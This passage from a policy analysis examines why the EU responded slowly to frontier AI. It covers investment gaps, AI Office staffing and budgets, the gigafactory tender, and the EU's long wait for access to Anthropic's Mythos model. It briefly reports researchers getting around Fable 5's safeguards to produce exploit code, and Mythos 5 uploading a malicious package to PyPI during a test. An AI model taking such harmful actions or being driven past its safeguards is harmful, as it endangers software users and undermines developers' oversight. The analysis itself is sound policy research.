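The Commission's highest estimate of the savings, €433 million, is roughly $500 million, or less than 1% of one year's difference in start-up funding. The comparison is rough, because a company that saves on compliance may also launch a product earlier, and investors may like simpler rules for reasons the estimate leaves out. Even so, the savings would need effects far larger than their own value to close much of the gap.

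Energy costs are high too. Draghi said that industrial electricity costs on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that electricity makes up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs. A European data centre that costs €100 million a year to run, including €40 million for electricity, would cost €80 million if electricity were half the price. It is therefore 25% more expensive to run, excluding the cost of chips. This matters a great deal to companies that train large models, but much less to start-ups that build on another company's model.

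European AI companies also have to sell in 27 national markets. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that these companies take 30% longer than American ones to close a sale to a business, and that their deals are half the size. They blame this largely on differing national rules. Regulation is a cause here, but EU regulation can also be part of the remedy, because a single EU law can replace 27 national ones. Draghi himself wants a "28th regime", an optional set of EU rules under which a company could operate in every member state on the same terms.

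European companies have been slow to use AI. Only about 10% of manufacturers used it in 2024, according to Draghi, although European companies hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation. This slow adoption makes it harder for local AI companies to grow. Legal uncertainty may deter some companies from using AI, but most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by then.

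Some analysts still see regulation as the main problem. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, revives a 2016 analysis that named constant change and complexity in the rules as the chief obstacle to innovation. Bruegel considers regulation only one possible contributor to Europe's problems and "probably not the most important". Neither view is based on measuring how much each cause contributes. But Europe's disadvantages in capital and energy are large, and they would remain even if the EU repealed the AI Act. Leaders were probably right that regulation burdens European companies somewhat, but relaxing the AI Act would probably not do much to help them catch up.

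### The fear of regulating alone

Governments might not adopt stricter rules for frontier models even if they all agreed that the rules were needed, because each could fear that it would bear the costs while others took the business. Macron made this point in 2023 when he warned against regulating "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", in the translation by Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology magazine.

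In a simple example with invented numbers, two governments, A and B, each decide whether to impose safety duties on AI developers. Duties in either place make AI safer for everyone, which is worth 2 points to each government. A government that imposes them loses 1 point because its own companies have to comply. If only one government regulates, investment worth 2 points moves from it to the other.

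If both regulate, each gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points. If A regulates alone, it gets 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, while B gets 2 + 2 = 4.

| | B regulates | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −1, B: 4 |
| **A waits** | A: 4, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A is better off waiting whatever B does. If B regulates, A gets 4 by waiting rather than 3 by regulating, and if B waits, A gets 0 rather than −1. The same is true for B, so both wait and get 0, although both would prefer the outcome in which they both regulate and get 3 each.

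The result depends on how much investment moves. Suppose the investment that moves is worth only half a point. A government that regulates alone then gets 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 it gets if neither regulates. One that waits while the other regulates gets 2.5, which is worse than the 3 it would get by regulating too. Each government therefore does best by regulating, whatever the other does. In this example, that holds as long as the investment that moves is worth less than 1 point, which is the safety benefit of a government's own rules minus their cost. A leader who overestimates how many companies will leave may therefore reject rules that would be in the country's interest.

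A shared law solves most of this problem within the EU. The AI Act binds all 27 countries, so France can't attract German developers by offering weaker rules. This helps explain why member states could accept binding duties in December 2023 that few would have imposed alone. The three governments behind the non-paper were also acting together, and they were concerned about competitors outside the EU.

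The fear that AI rules will drive investment away has more basis when the competitor is the United States, China or Britain, but a developer that moves from Paris to California still has to comply with the AI Act if it wants European customers. Most of the evidence suggests that companies leave for capital and customers, so AI rules probably drive away little investment.

The same logic applies more strongly to subsidies. Draghi cites International Monetary Fund research finding that state aid in one EU country often reduces growth in its neighbours. EU governments spent nearly €190 billion on state aid in 2023, most of it outside joint European projects. Each government has a reason to support its own national champion, as Germany did with Aleph Alpha and France with Mistral, even if Europe would do better with one larger effort.

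The fear of losing business can't explain why so few governments set up teams to test frontier models. Such a team costs taxpayers money but imposes almost nothing on companies, so it gives investors little reason to leave. Governments may instead have held back because each hoped to learn from a team that another country or the AI Office had paid for.

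## Staff, budgets and divided responsibility

A fourth explanation for Europe's slow response to frontier AI is that the EU has too few specialists who can test models, too little money it can spend within months, and too little clarity about who is in charge when a model causes trouble. It therefore moves slowly even when the law lets it act. The AI Office's AI Safety unit, which studies frontier models, had 36 people in late July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

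A staff shortage explains the slow response only if it was hard to avoid. If ministers could have ended the shortage cheaply but spent the money on something else, their priorities are the underlying cause of the delay.

### Hiring for the AI Office

In early 2024 the Commission told national diplomats that the AI Office would need about 100 people. Euronews (2024) reported from the minutes that the Commission planned to transfer 20 from its own departments and find the other 80 elsewhere. By May the planned staff had grown to 140, according to Eunews (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number.

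| Date | Whole AI Office | AI Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned | |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | | 36 |

The 2025 figures come from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The June figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The June figure of "over 40" doesn't match the 36 from a few weeks later, perhaps because one count includes people the other leaves out. By either count, the unit has less than a third of the office's staff. Other units fund robotics research, promote AI in healthcare or run international projects.

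Transformer gives several reasons for the Commission's slow hiring. Job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay. That is a good salary in most European professions, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission has rigid pay scales, so it can rarely offer a sought-after candidate more. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is unwritten pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The process takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

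Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, doubts that more posts would solve the problem, because few Europeans have the right skills. Many of those with the skills move to the United States, and others prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The office has made some strong appointments, including researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. But in 2025 at least two of its staff left for the British institute, which recruits people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

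Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The Commission has since filled it. The Safety unit also had no permanent head that autumn, when the duties for general-purpose models had already begun and officials were supposed to be preparing to enforce them.

The unit has to judge companies' risk assessments and follow up incidents, and it needs enough expertise to test models for dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The AI Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising some AI systems. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the non-profit Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament,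 wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

### What the Scientific Panel adds

The Scientific Panel gives the office some of the expertise it can't hire. The Commission had appointed the panel's 60 members by early June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They serve two-year terms and advise on how to test models, which models to classify as systemic-risk, and what the risks are.

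The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. The Commission can then appoint experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation, as Christoph explains. The office could bring in a virologist for a few weeks to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, instead of employing one all year.

Outside experts can't replace permanent staff, though. Someone in the office has to notice that a model needs testing, negotiate access with the company, and turn the results into a decision that will stand up in court. The Commission also appointed the panel late, 22 months after the Act entered into force and two months before gaining the power to evaluate models.

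Staffing at national level has been slow too. Many governments were late to name their authorities. A government that has named one must still pay for inspectors, and the Act requires "adequate" resources without setting an amount. These gaps affect the oversight of software used in hiring and of medical devices, but have little effect on the response to frontier models, which the Commission supervises alone.

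### A budget fixed seven years ahead

The EU plans its spending in a "multiannual financial framework", which sets a ceiling for each broad category over seven years. All 27 governments have to agree on it, and Parliament has to consent. The governments adopted the current one, for 2021–2027, in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. If a new need arises partway through, the Commission usually has to take money from another programme or persuade every government to reopen the deal.

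Before the AI Office opened, Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would pay for it and whether it would have enough staff. According to Euronews, the Commission replied that it was not counting on any extra money in the 2021–2027 budget.

The rules were more flexible than that answer suggests. A seven-year budget slows new spending, but leaders can change it for something they consider urgent. On 1 February 2024, the day that report appeared, EU leaders agreed to revise the same budget and add €50 billion in loans and grants for Ukraine. The Commission had also asked for €10 billion for strategic technologies, including AI, but the leaders cut this to €1.5 billion, all of it for defence.

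### The gigafactories, from promise to tender

The clearest test of the budget argument is the plan for gigafactories, which are meant to let European companies train frontier models. When von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025, €20 billion of its €200 billion target was for four or five gigafactories. According to a Council of the EU document from the time, each would cost €3 billion to €5 billion, sums that required private partners.

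| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Von der Leyen announces the plan |
| December 2025 | The European Investment Bank agrees to help bidders; the tender slips to early 2026 |
| Early 2026 | A new regulation allows the EU to support gigafactories |
| May 2026 | The tender slips again, to July |
| 30 July 2026 | The tender opens for up to seven sites, with bids due on 12 November |
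| October 2026 | The deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for the first of two lots moves to 4 February 2027 |

The EU's AI gigafactory plan took 17 months to get from announcement to tender, as long as an average EU law takes to pass. In The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, Maria Nowicka, a researcher at Interface, said she had lost count of the delays. The organisers plan to choose the winners in early 2027 and expect the sites to open within 18 months of that, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. On that schedule, European companies could use the new chips in the second half of 2028, more than five years after GPT-4 was released.

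The figures that von der Leyen gave in Dublin, about €30 billion for seven sites, are hardly more generous to each site than the 2025 plan:

€20 billion ÷ 5 = €4 billion a site

€30 billion ÷ 7 = €4.3 billion a site

Most of this money is not yet certain. According to DW, the EU and its member states are supposed to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion, from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. Member states must at least match both sums. If they match the €1 billion, committed public money comes to €2 billion, about 7% of the €30 billion total.

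The way the EU provides the money adds to the uncertainty. It does not pay for construction but promises to buy computing time once a site is running, up to 17% of what the computing equipment costs. If that equipment costs €4 billion, the EU's share is at most:

0.17 × €4 billion = €680 million

Participating states have to promise at least the same amount again. If they promise only the minimum, the operator has to raise the remaining €2.64 billion elsewhere and also fund construction of the site before any public payments arrive. Banks lend more readily to a company with a guaranteed customer, but much of the guarantee here depends on a budget that doesn't exist yet.

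Companies have become more cautious. About 70 had shown interest in the original plan, but by mid-2026 observers expected about 10 bids, according to The Next Web. That comparison exaggerates the loss of interest, because many companies joined forces and the organisers expected at most one bid per country. Still, at least two groups were reconsidering. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had become less enthusiastic about the long and complicated tender and was building its own data centre near Berlin.

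Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October the Commission extended the deadline for AI gigafactory bids because it had received none. The original deadline was still three weeks away, though, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. The next extension is better evidence of a budget problem, because it was meant to let all member states finish their national budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders who had already entered an offer in the online portal had to enter it again.

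Some companies are still interested in building gigafactories. Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid on 16 November for one spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The bid is unusual because it crosses borders. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called it "completely stupid" to plan gigafactories country by country, arguing that a serious effort would have to be European and much larger.

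The budget cycle therefore explains a good part of the delay in investment, but not all of it. Eighteen governments have signed up to buy computing time together, and any of them could have set aside national money earlier. The budget cycle also doesn't stop private investment. The Japanese company SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion for data centres in France, more than twice the whole gigafactory plan.

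### The European Frontier AI Initiative

In October 2025 the Commission announced a second programme for catching up, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in which France and Germany are partners. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected it to become the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world and to launch in the first quarter of 2026. During that quarter the AI Office was still inviting experts to join a discussion forum.

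The forum first met in April 2026, and in July the AI Office published a summary of what more than 100 experts had said or written. The experts warned that the next one to two years "could be decisive" for Europe to reach a position of strength, which is less definite than the two-year deadline for catching up that people sometimes attribute to the report. They also named computing infrastructure and energy as the most urgent two-year priorities. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) states that the report is not the Commission's official position.

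The experts said that frontier AI had to become a political priority and that the institutions needed enough capacity to follow through. The AI Office announced that it would next group their recommendations by priority. That was a sensible step, but nine months had passed since the Commission announced the initiative, and the experts had just said that the next one or two years might decide the outcome. The gigafactories, which are meant to provide the computing power, will open after those two years.

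### One model, several authorities

More staff and money would not give the AI Office authority over national security, which under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union is "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments insist on this because intelligence services depend on secrecy, including for information that allies share on condition that it isn't passed on. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but the Commission still can't run an intelligence service or tell one what to investigate.

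Product safety, cybersecurity and defence used to be separate enough for this division to work. A capable general-purpose model raises questions in all of them at once. Suppose a company in California releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software:

| Question | Who deals with it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Did the company assess and reduce the risks? | The AI Office |
| Is a medical device that another company built on the model safe? | National product authorities |
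| Which hospitals and power companies have to fix their software first? | National cybersecurity agencies, with help from ENISA |
| Could a hostile state use the model in an attack? | Intelligence services and defence ministries |

If German officials discovered that an AI model could break into hospital systems, they could warn the hospitals, but they could not use the AI Act to make its developer add safeguards. Only the Commission can do that, through its AI Office, which might not hear about intelligence showing that a foreign army was already using the model. This division of responsibility works only if officials pass information on quickly, but national intelligence services decide for themselves what to share with Brussels.

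National governments have organised their own expertise in different ways. In early 2025 France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and AI security, as a network of existing bodies. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and a testing laboratory. INESIA brings security officials and AI researchers together, which the AI Office can't do on its own, but INESIA has no power to regulate companies.

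Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a large agency under the interior ministry, protects the federal government's networks, warns companies about security flaws, and tests and certifies IT products. It is well placed to study how an AI model might help hackers or how attackers might manipulate the model. Biological weapons and models that deceive their developers are further from its usual work.

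Coordination can also be poor within a country. In a report on the government site Vie publique, French state auditors found that the first phase of France's AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, had complex governance and incomplete budget tracking. By contrast, the EU has centralised the supervision of frontier model providers, which, as Christoph notes, avoids the uneven enforcement that slowed the GDPR across 27 countries.

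Divided responsibility also lets a country act without waiting for the others. France didn't need the agreement of the other 26 governments to set up INESIA. Germany could have set up a similar institute too, but still had none in late 2025. The treaty explains why the EU has no common body for AI and security, but not why so few governments built their own.

### Shortage or low priority

The strongest sign that the AI Office's shortage is a matter of priorities is how little it would cost to fix. Suppose the office hired another 100 specialists and spent €250,000 a year on each, including equipment and computing. Over a seven-year budget, that would come to:

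100 × €250,000 × 7 = €175 million

The Commission has proposed a €410 billion European Competitiveness Fund for 2028–2034, according to Kroet (2025). The extra specialists would cost about 0.04% of that amount.

The Commission has also put more resources into enforcing another technology law than into enforcing the AI Act. Virkkunen promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for online platforms such as X and TikTok, according to an opinion article in the European Business Review. One reason for the difference is that lawmakers let the Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them, so the DSA team depends less on the seven-year budget. The AI Act has no such fee for providers of general-purpose models, although lawmakers knew of this option from the DSA, which they had adopted in 2022.

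The EU could have hired faster than it did, though probably not as fast as a country that recruits from the whole world. More money would not remove every obstacle, because European specialists are scarce and no public employer can match the pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Britain's institute also pays far less than those companies, and it had about 90 technical staff two years after it opened. The EU also has discretion over some of its hiring rules. The citizenship requirement for temporary staff allows exceptions, and the EU does not have to balance nationalities in a team of 40.

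One counterargument is that a small team of experts is enough, because few companies develop frontier models and the Act makes them do most of the testing themselves. Eight large developers either signed the safety chapter of the code of practice or, like Meta, publicly refused. A unit of 36 could assign four or five people to each. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen. The unit can also call on the Scientific Panel.

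The AI Office's record gives this reply some support, since the Office had the code ready on time and sent its first formal requests for information promptly. The DSA also shows that a larger team doesn't guarantee quick results. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, a few months after the main duties for the largest platforms began, but took another two years to impose a fine.

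Four or five people can read a company's reports and ask good questions about them, but they would struggle to test each new model themselves for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, especially if the company releases several models a year. In the AI Office's first four months, it asked many questions and there were no reported model evaluations, which fits this pattern. A staff shortage may not be the reason, since officials may have wanted to see the answers before demanding access. But a government that relies on companies' answers learns about a new capability when the companies choose to describe it, or when something goes wrong.

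Governments are negotiating the 2028–2034 budget, their best chance in years to fund a larger team. If they leave out the funding, they could still add it in a midterm revision, like the one in 2024, but the next regular budget doesn't start until 2035.

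## Dependence on American AI companies

Another explanation for Europe's late and lenient response is its dependence on American AI companies. These companies make the leading models, so European governments find out what the models can do only when a company or the US government lets them. In April 2026, for example, even a much larger AI Office could not have tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because Anthropic had not given it the model. European governments also hesitate to regulate these companies because they fear that the United States will impose tariffs or cut off access.

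### Five months of waiting for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model was better than most humans at finding security flaws in software, and it held back a general release because attackers could use the same ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could fix their own systems first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test Mythos.

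The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May, and its officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of the month. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

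On 12 June, before ENISA had received anything, a US export-control order cut off all foreign users. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, but a day later the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some press reports suggest that ENISA already had the model in June, but the Commission's statement is better evidence.

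On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic had released to selected partners in June. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Counting from the April announcement, and taking 1 June as the date of the offer, the wait breaks down as follows:

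55 days until the offer + 11 days until the US order + 18 days under the order + 72 days after it = 156 days

The order therefore accounts for only about 12% of the wait, but the US government's influence extended beyond the order. The government had opposed wider access in the spring and still had a say over foreign partners in July.

OpenAI moved much faster. On 7 May it began a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Within days, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In September, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

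OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous while its rival was being criticized in Europe. But both companies are American and answer to the same government, so dependence on the United States can't by itself explain why ENISA waited a week for one model and five months for the other.

### The reasons for holding Mythos back

Anthropic's main reason was the risk of misuse, which it cited repeatedly, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. It also held that the US government had to approve any access for foreign governments, according to Quartz (2026), which cites earlier CNBC reporting.

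That approval was hard to get. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme, citing security and concern that serving more users would leave too little computing capacity (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

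Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave Schaefer (2026) another possible reason in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. He said that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". The Decoder similarly argues that Anthropic was willing to cooperate, since it had signed the EU's code of practice, but that Europe had no public body that could work with it at the same technical level. If that is right, Europe's staffing problem explains part of its access problem.

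Companies may also avoid testers who can punish them. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with Britain's institute because it has no regulatory power. The Mythos case fits this theory poorly, since ENISA doesn't regulate AI models either, yet it waited five months. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered its model to the AI Office, which was about to gain the power to fine the company.

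### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either one, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

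The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. US officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate because every model it tested on the exploit task, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders. It also reports that a White House official told Politico that export controls had been a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

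Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and fix them, work on standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised US agencies early access to its most capable new models.

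Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

European governments had little influence on any of this. The Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026) and held talks with the White House. Even Britain, one of the closest American allies, heard there was "zero chance" of an exception, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic and the US government settled the terms between themselves and did not guarantee access for Europe.

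### Information, legal power and bargaining strength

"Europe had no access" can mean that officials lacked information, the legal power to demand it, or the bargaining strength to get it without that power. The AI Act's new powers helped with some of these problems more than others.

The Commission did have information about Mythos. By 4 May Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Two days later, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, warned members of the European Parliament that other models would soon have similar abilities. By the end of May the Commission said it had received "extensive information" on the risks (Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*).

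The Commission lacked a way to check what Anthropic told it. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Europeans learned from a public disclosure by Anthropic that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a badly configured test.

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could ask for access to models but not demand it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in May that it would ensure it got Mythos after that date if it needed to. The AI Office can now demand access, but only to models that fall under the Act. Laura Caroli, who worked on the law, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. Fable 5 was clearly on the market, but Mythos 5 was a harder case while only American organisations had it, because it is disputed how far the Act covers models not on sale in the EU.

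The new power is also narrower than many Europeans wanted. It is for supervising AI companies and doesn't entitle a bank in Frankfurt to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software.

The AI Act gives the EU little extra bargaining power with the US government. If another American order barred foreigners from using a model, Anthropic would have to break US law to give the AI Office access. The Commission could threaten a fine, but it would struggle to prove intent or negligence by a company that was obeying its own government.

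ENISA got access to Mythos through negotiation, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers or pressure from Parliament helped. The threat of an order from the AI Office may have sped up the last stage, since access came 39 days after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had offered access two months before they took effect.

### American pressure on EU rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that target American companies. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code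 of practice for general-purpose models.

The dispute became part of the trade talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In November, Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower steel tariffs.

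The effect on AI policy is harder to establish. The Commission received the code of practice in July 2025 and endorsed it weeks later, despite the American letter. It withdrew the AI liability directive, but Vance's speech can't have been the cause, because the Commission adopted the work programme containing that decision on the same day. Earlier American complaints might have contributed.

The AI Omnibus is the most likely case of American influence. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that, according to a senior EU official, the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This is evidence of contact and perhaps of influence. But European companies were also asking for the delay that the Omnibus introduced, and a successful American campaign would probably have targeted the duties for model developers first, which the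 final law left in place.

Enforcement of other EU digital laws suggests that threats can slow a decision without stopping it. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Press reports said the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the decision for several days over concerns about the tariff talks. The Commission also fined X €120 million that December.

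In July 2026, while access to Mythos was still undecided, Regnier said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Commission then started enforcing the model rules on schedule and sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fear argument. A weaker version is still possible, because if officials decided not to propose a rule for fear of tariffs, there would be almost no evidence of it.

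American policy also became less consistent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release, and the government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as a shift towards ad hoc government control. These requests make it harder for American officials to argue that only Europeans are preoccupied with checks on frontier models.

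### Weak or unwilling?

Europe has real bargaining strength against AI companies. The EU has about 450 million people, and the largest developers want to sell to them. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €40 billion a year and makes 20% of them in the EU. These figures are invented, but they show why it would be unlikely to leave:

Sales lost by leaving: 0.20 × €40 billion = €8 billion a year

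Maximum fine under the model rules: 0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The fine is the smaller loss unless profits on European sales are very low. An order to withdraw a model from the market is a stronger threat because it puts some of the €8 billion at risk.

The usual example of European leverage over the US government is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Without new machines, chipmakers could not keep expanding production of the chips that train frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that no system of export controls on frontier AI can work without the countries that control such parts of the supply chain, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

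But an ASML embargo would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, as well as every European company that buys their chips. It would take effect slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. The US government could easily retaliate, because ASML depends on American components. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the Commission can't make the threat alone. The threat of an embargo might help deter a long American ban, but a threat to stop chip production wouldn't be credible in a dispute over one agency's access to one model.

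*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) proposes computing power as another source of strength for Europe. Anthropic needed it so badly that by May 2026 it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. An AI company that relied on European data centres would have more reason to treat Europe as a partner. A reader commenting on the article raises the good objection that the June order applied to Anthropic as an American company, wherever its servers were. If the data centres were in Europe, a ban would do more harm to the United States, but the United States could still impose one.

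European governments have also made little use of their bargaining power. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thinks they could have negotiated guaranteed early access to highly capable models before they needed it. In April, Daniel Privitera, the founder of the AI non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. Unless they received private assurances, they missed a chance to ask for access in return.

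Europe was therefore vulnerable to a sudden order from the US government, but it was also unprepared. Earlier agreements with the companies and a team able to handle the models securely might have given ENISA access before June, although they would not have prevented the order.

### How much harm the cut-off did

A week into the ban, Shamir wrote that it would probably do Europe little harm in the short term. He expected the United States to restore access soon, partly because the order also shut out foreign employees whom American labs needed. It did so 11 days later. He also argued that other models were good enough for most work, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and comparable to Fable 5, and open models were only months behind. He added that European public services did not yet rely heavily on the leading American models. A commentary by the IAPP similarly notes that Europeans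 lost Anthropic's two most capable models while its others kept running.

Shamir's argument is convincing for ordinary users. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order came, so few businesses can have depended on it. Shamir makes an exception for some cyber defence, where the best model may find a flaw that weaker ones miss.

The longer wait for Mythos could have mattered more than the 18-day ban. Large American banks could use Mythos to check their systems in the spring, while European banks, many of which run old software, could not. Europeans benefited when companies such as Microsoft and Apple fixed their widely used products, but those companies don't check the software that European banks wrote for themselves.

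Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told Parliament in May that the lack of access was no "doomsday", because companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less advanced models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said that basic precautions also protect against many AI-assisted attacks. According to LaCasse, only 21 of the 27 member states had by then put NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law, and the other six could have improved their defences without anyone's permission.

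### AI sovereignty as a policy aim

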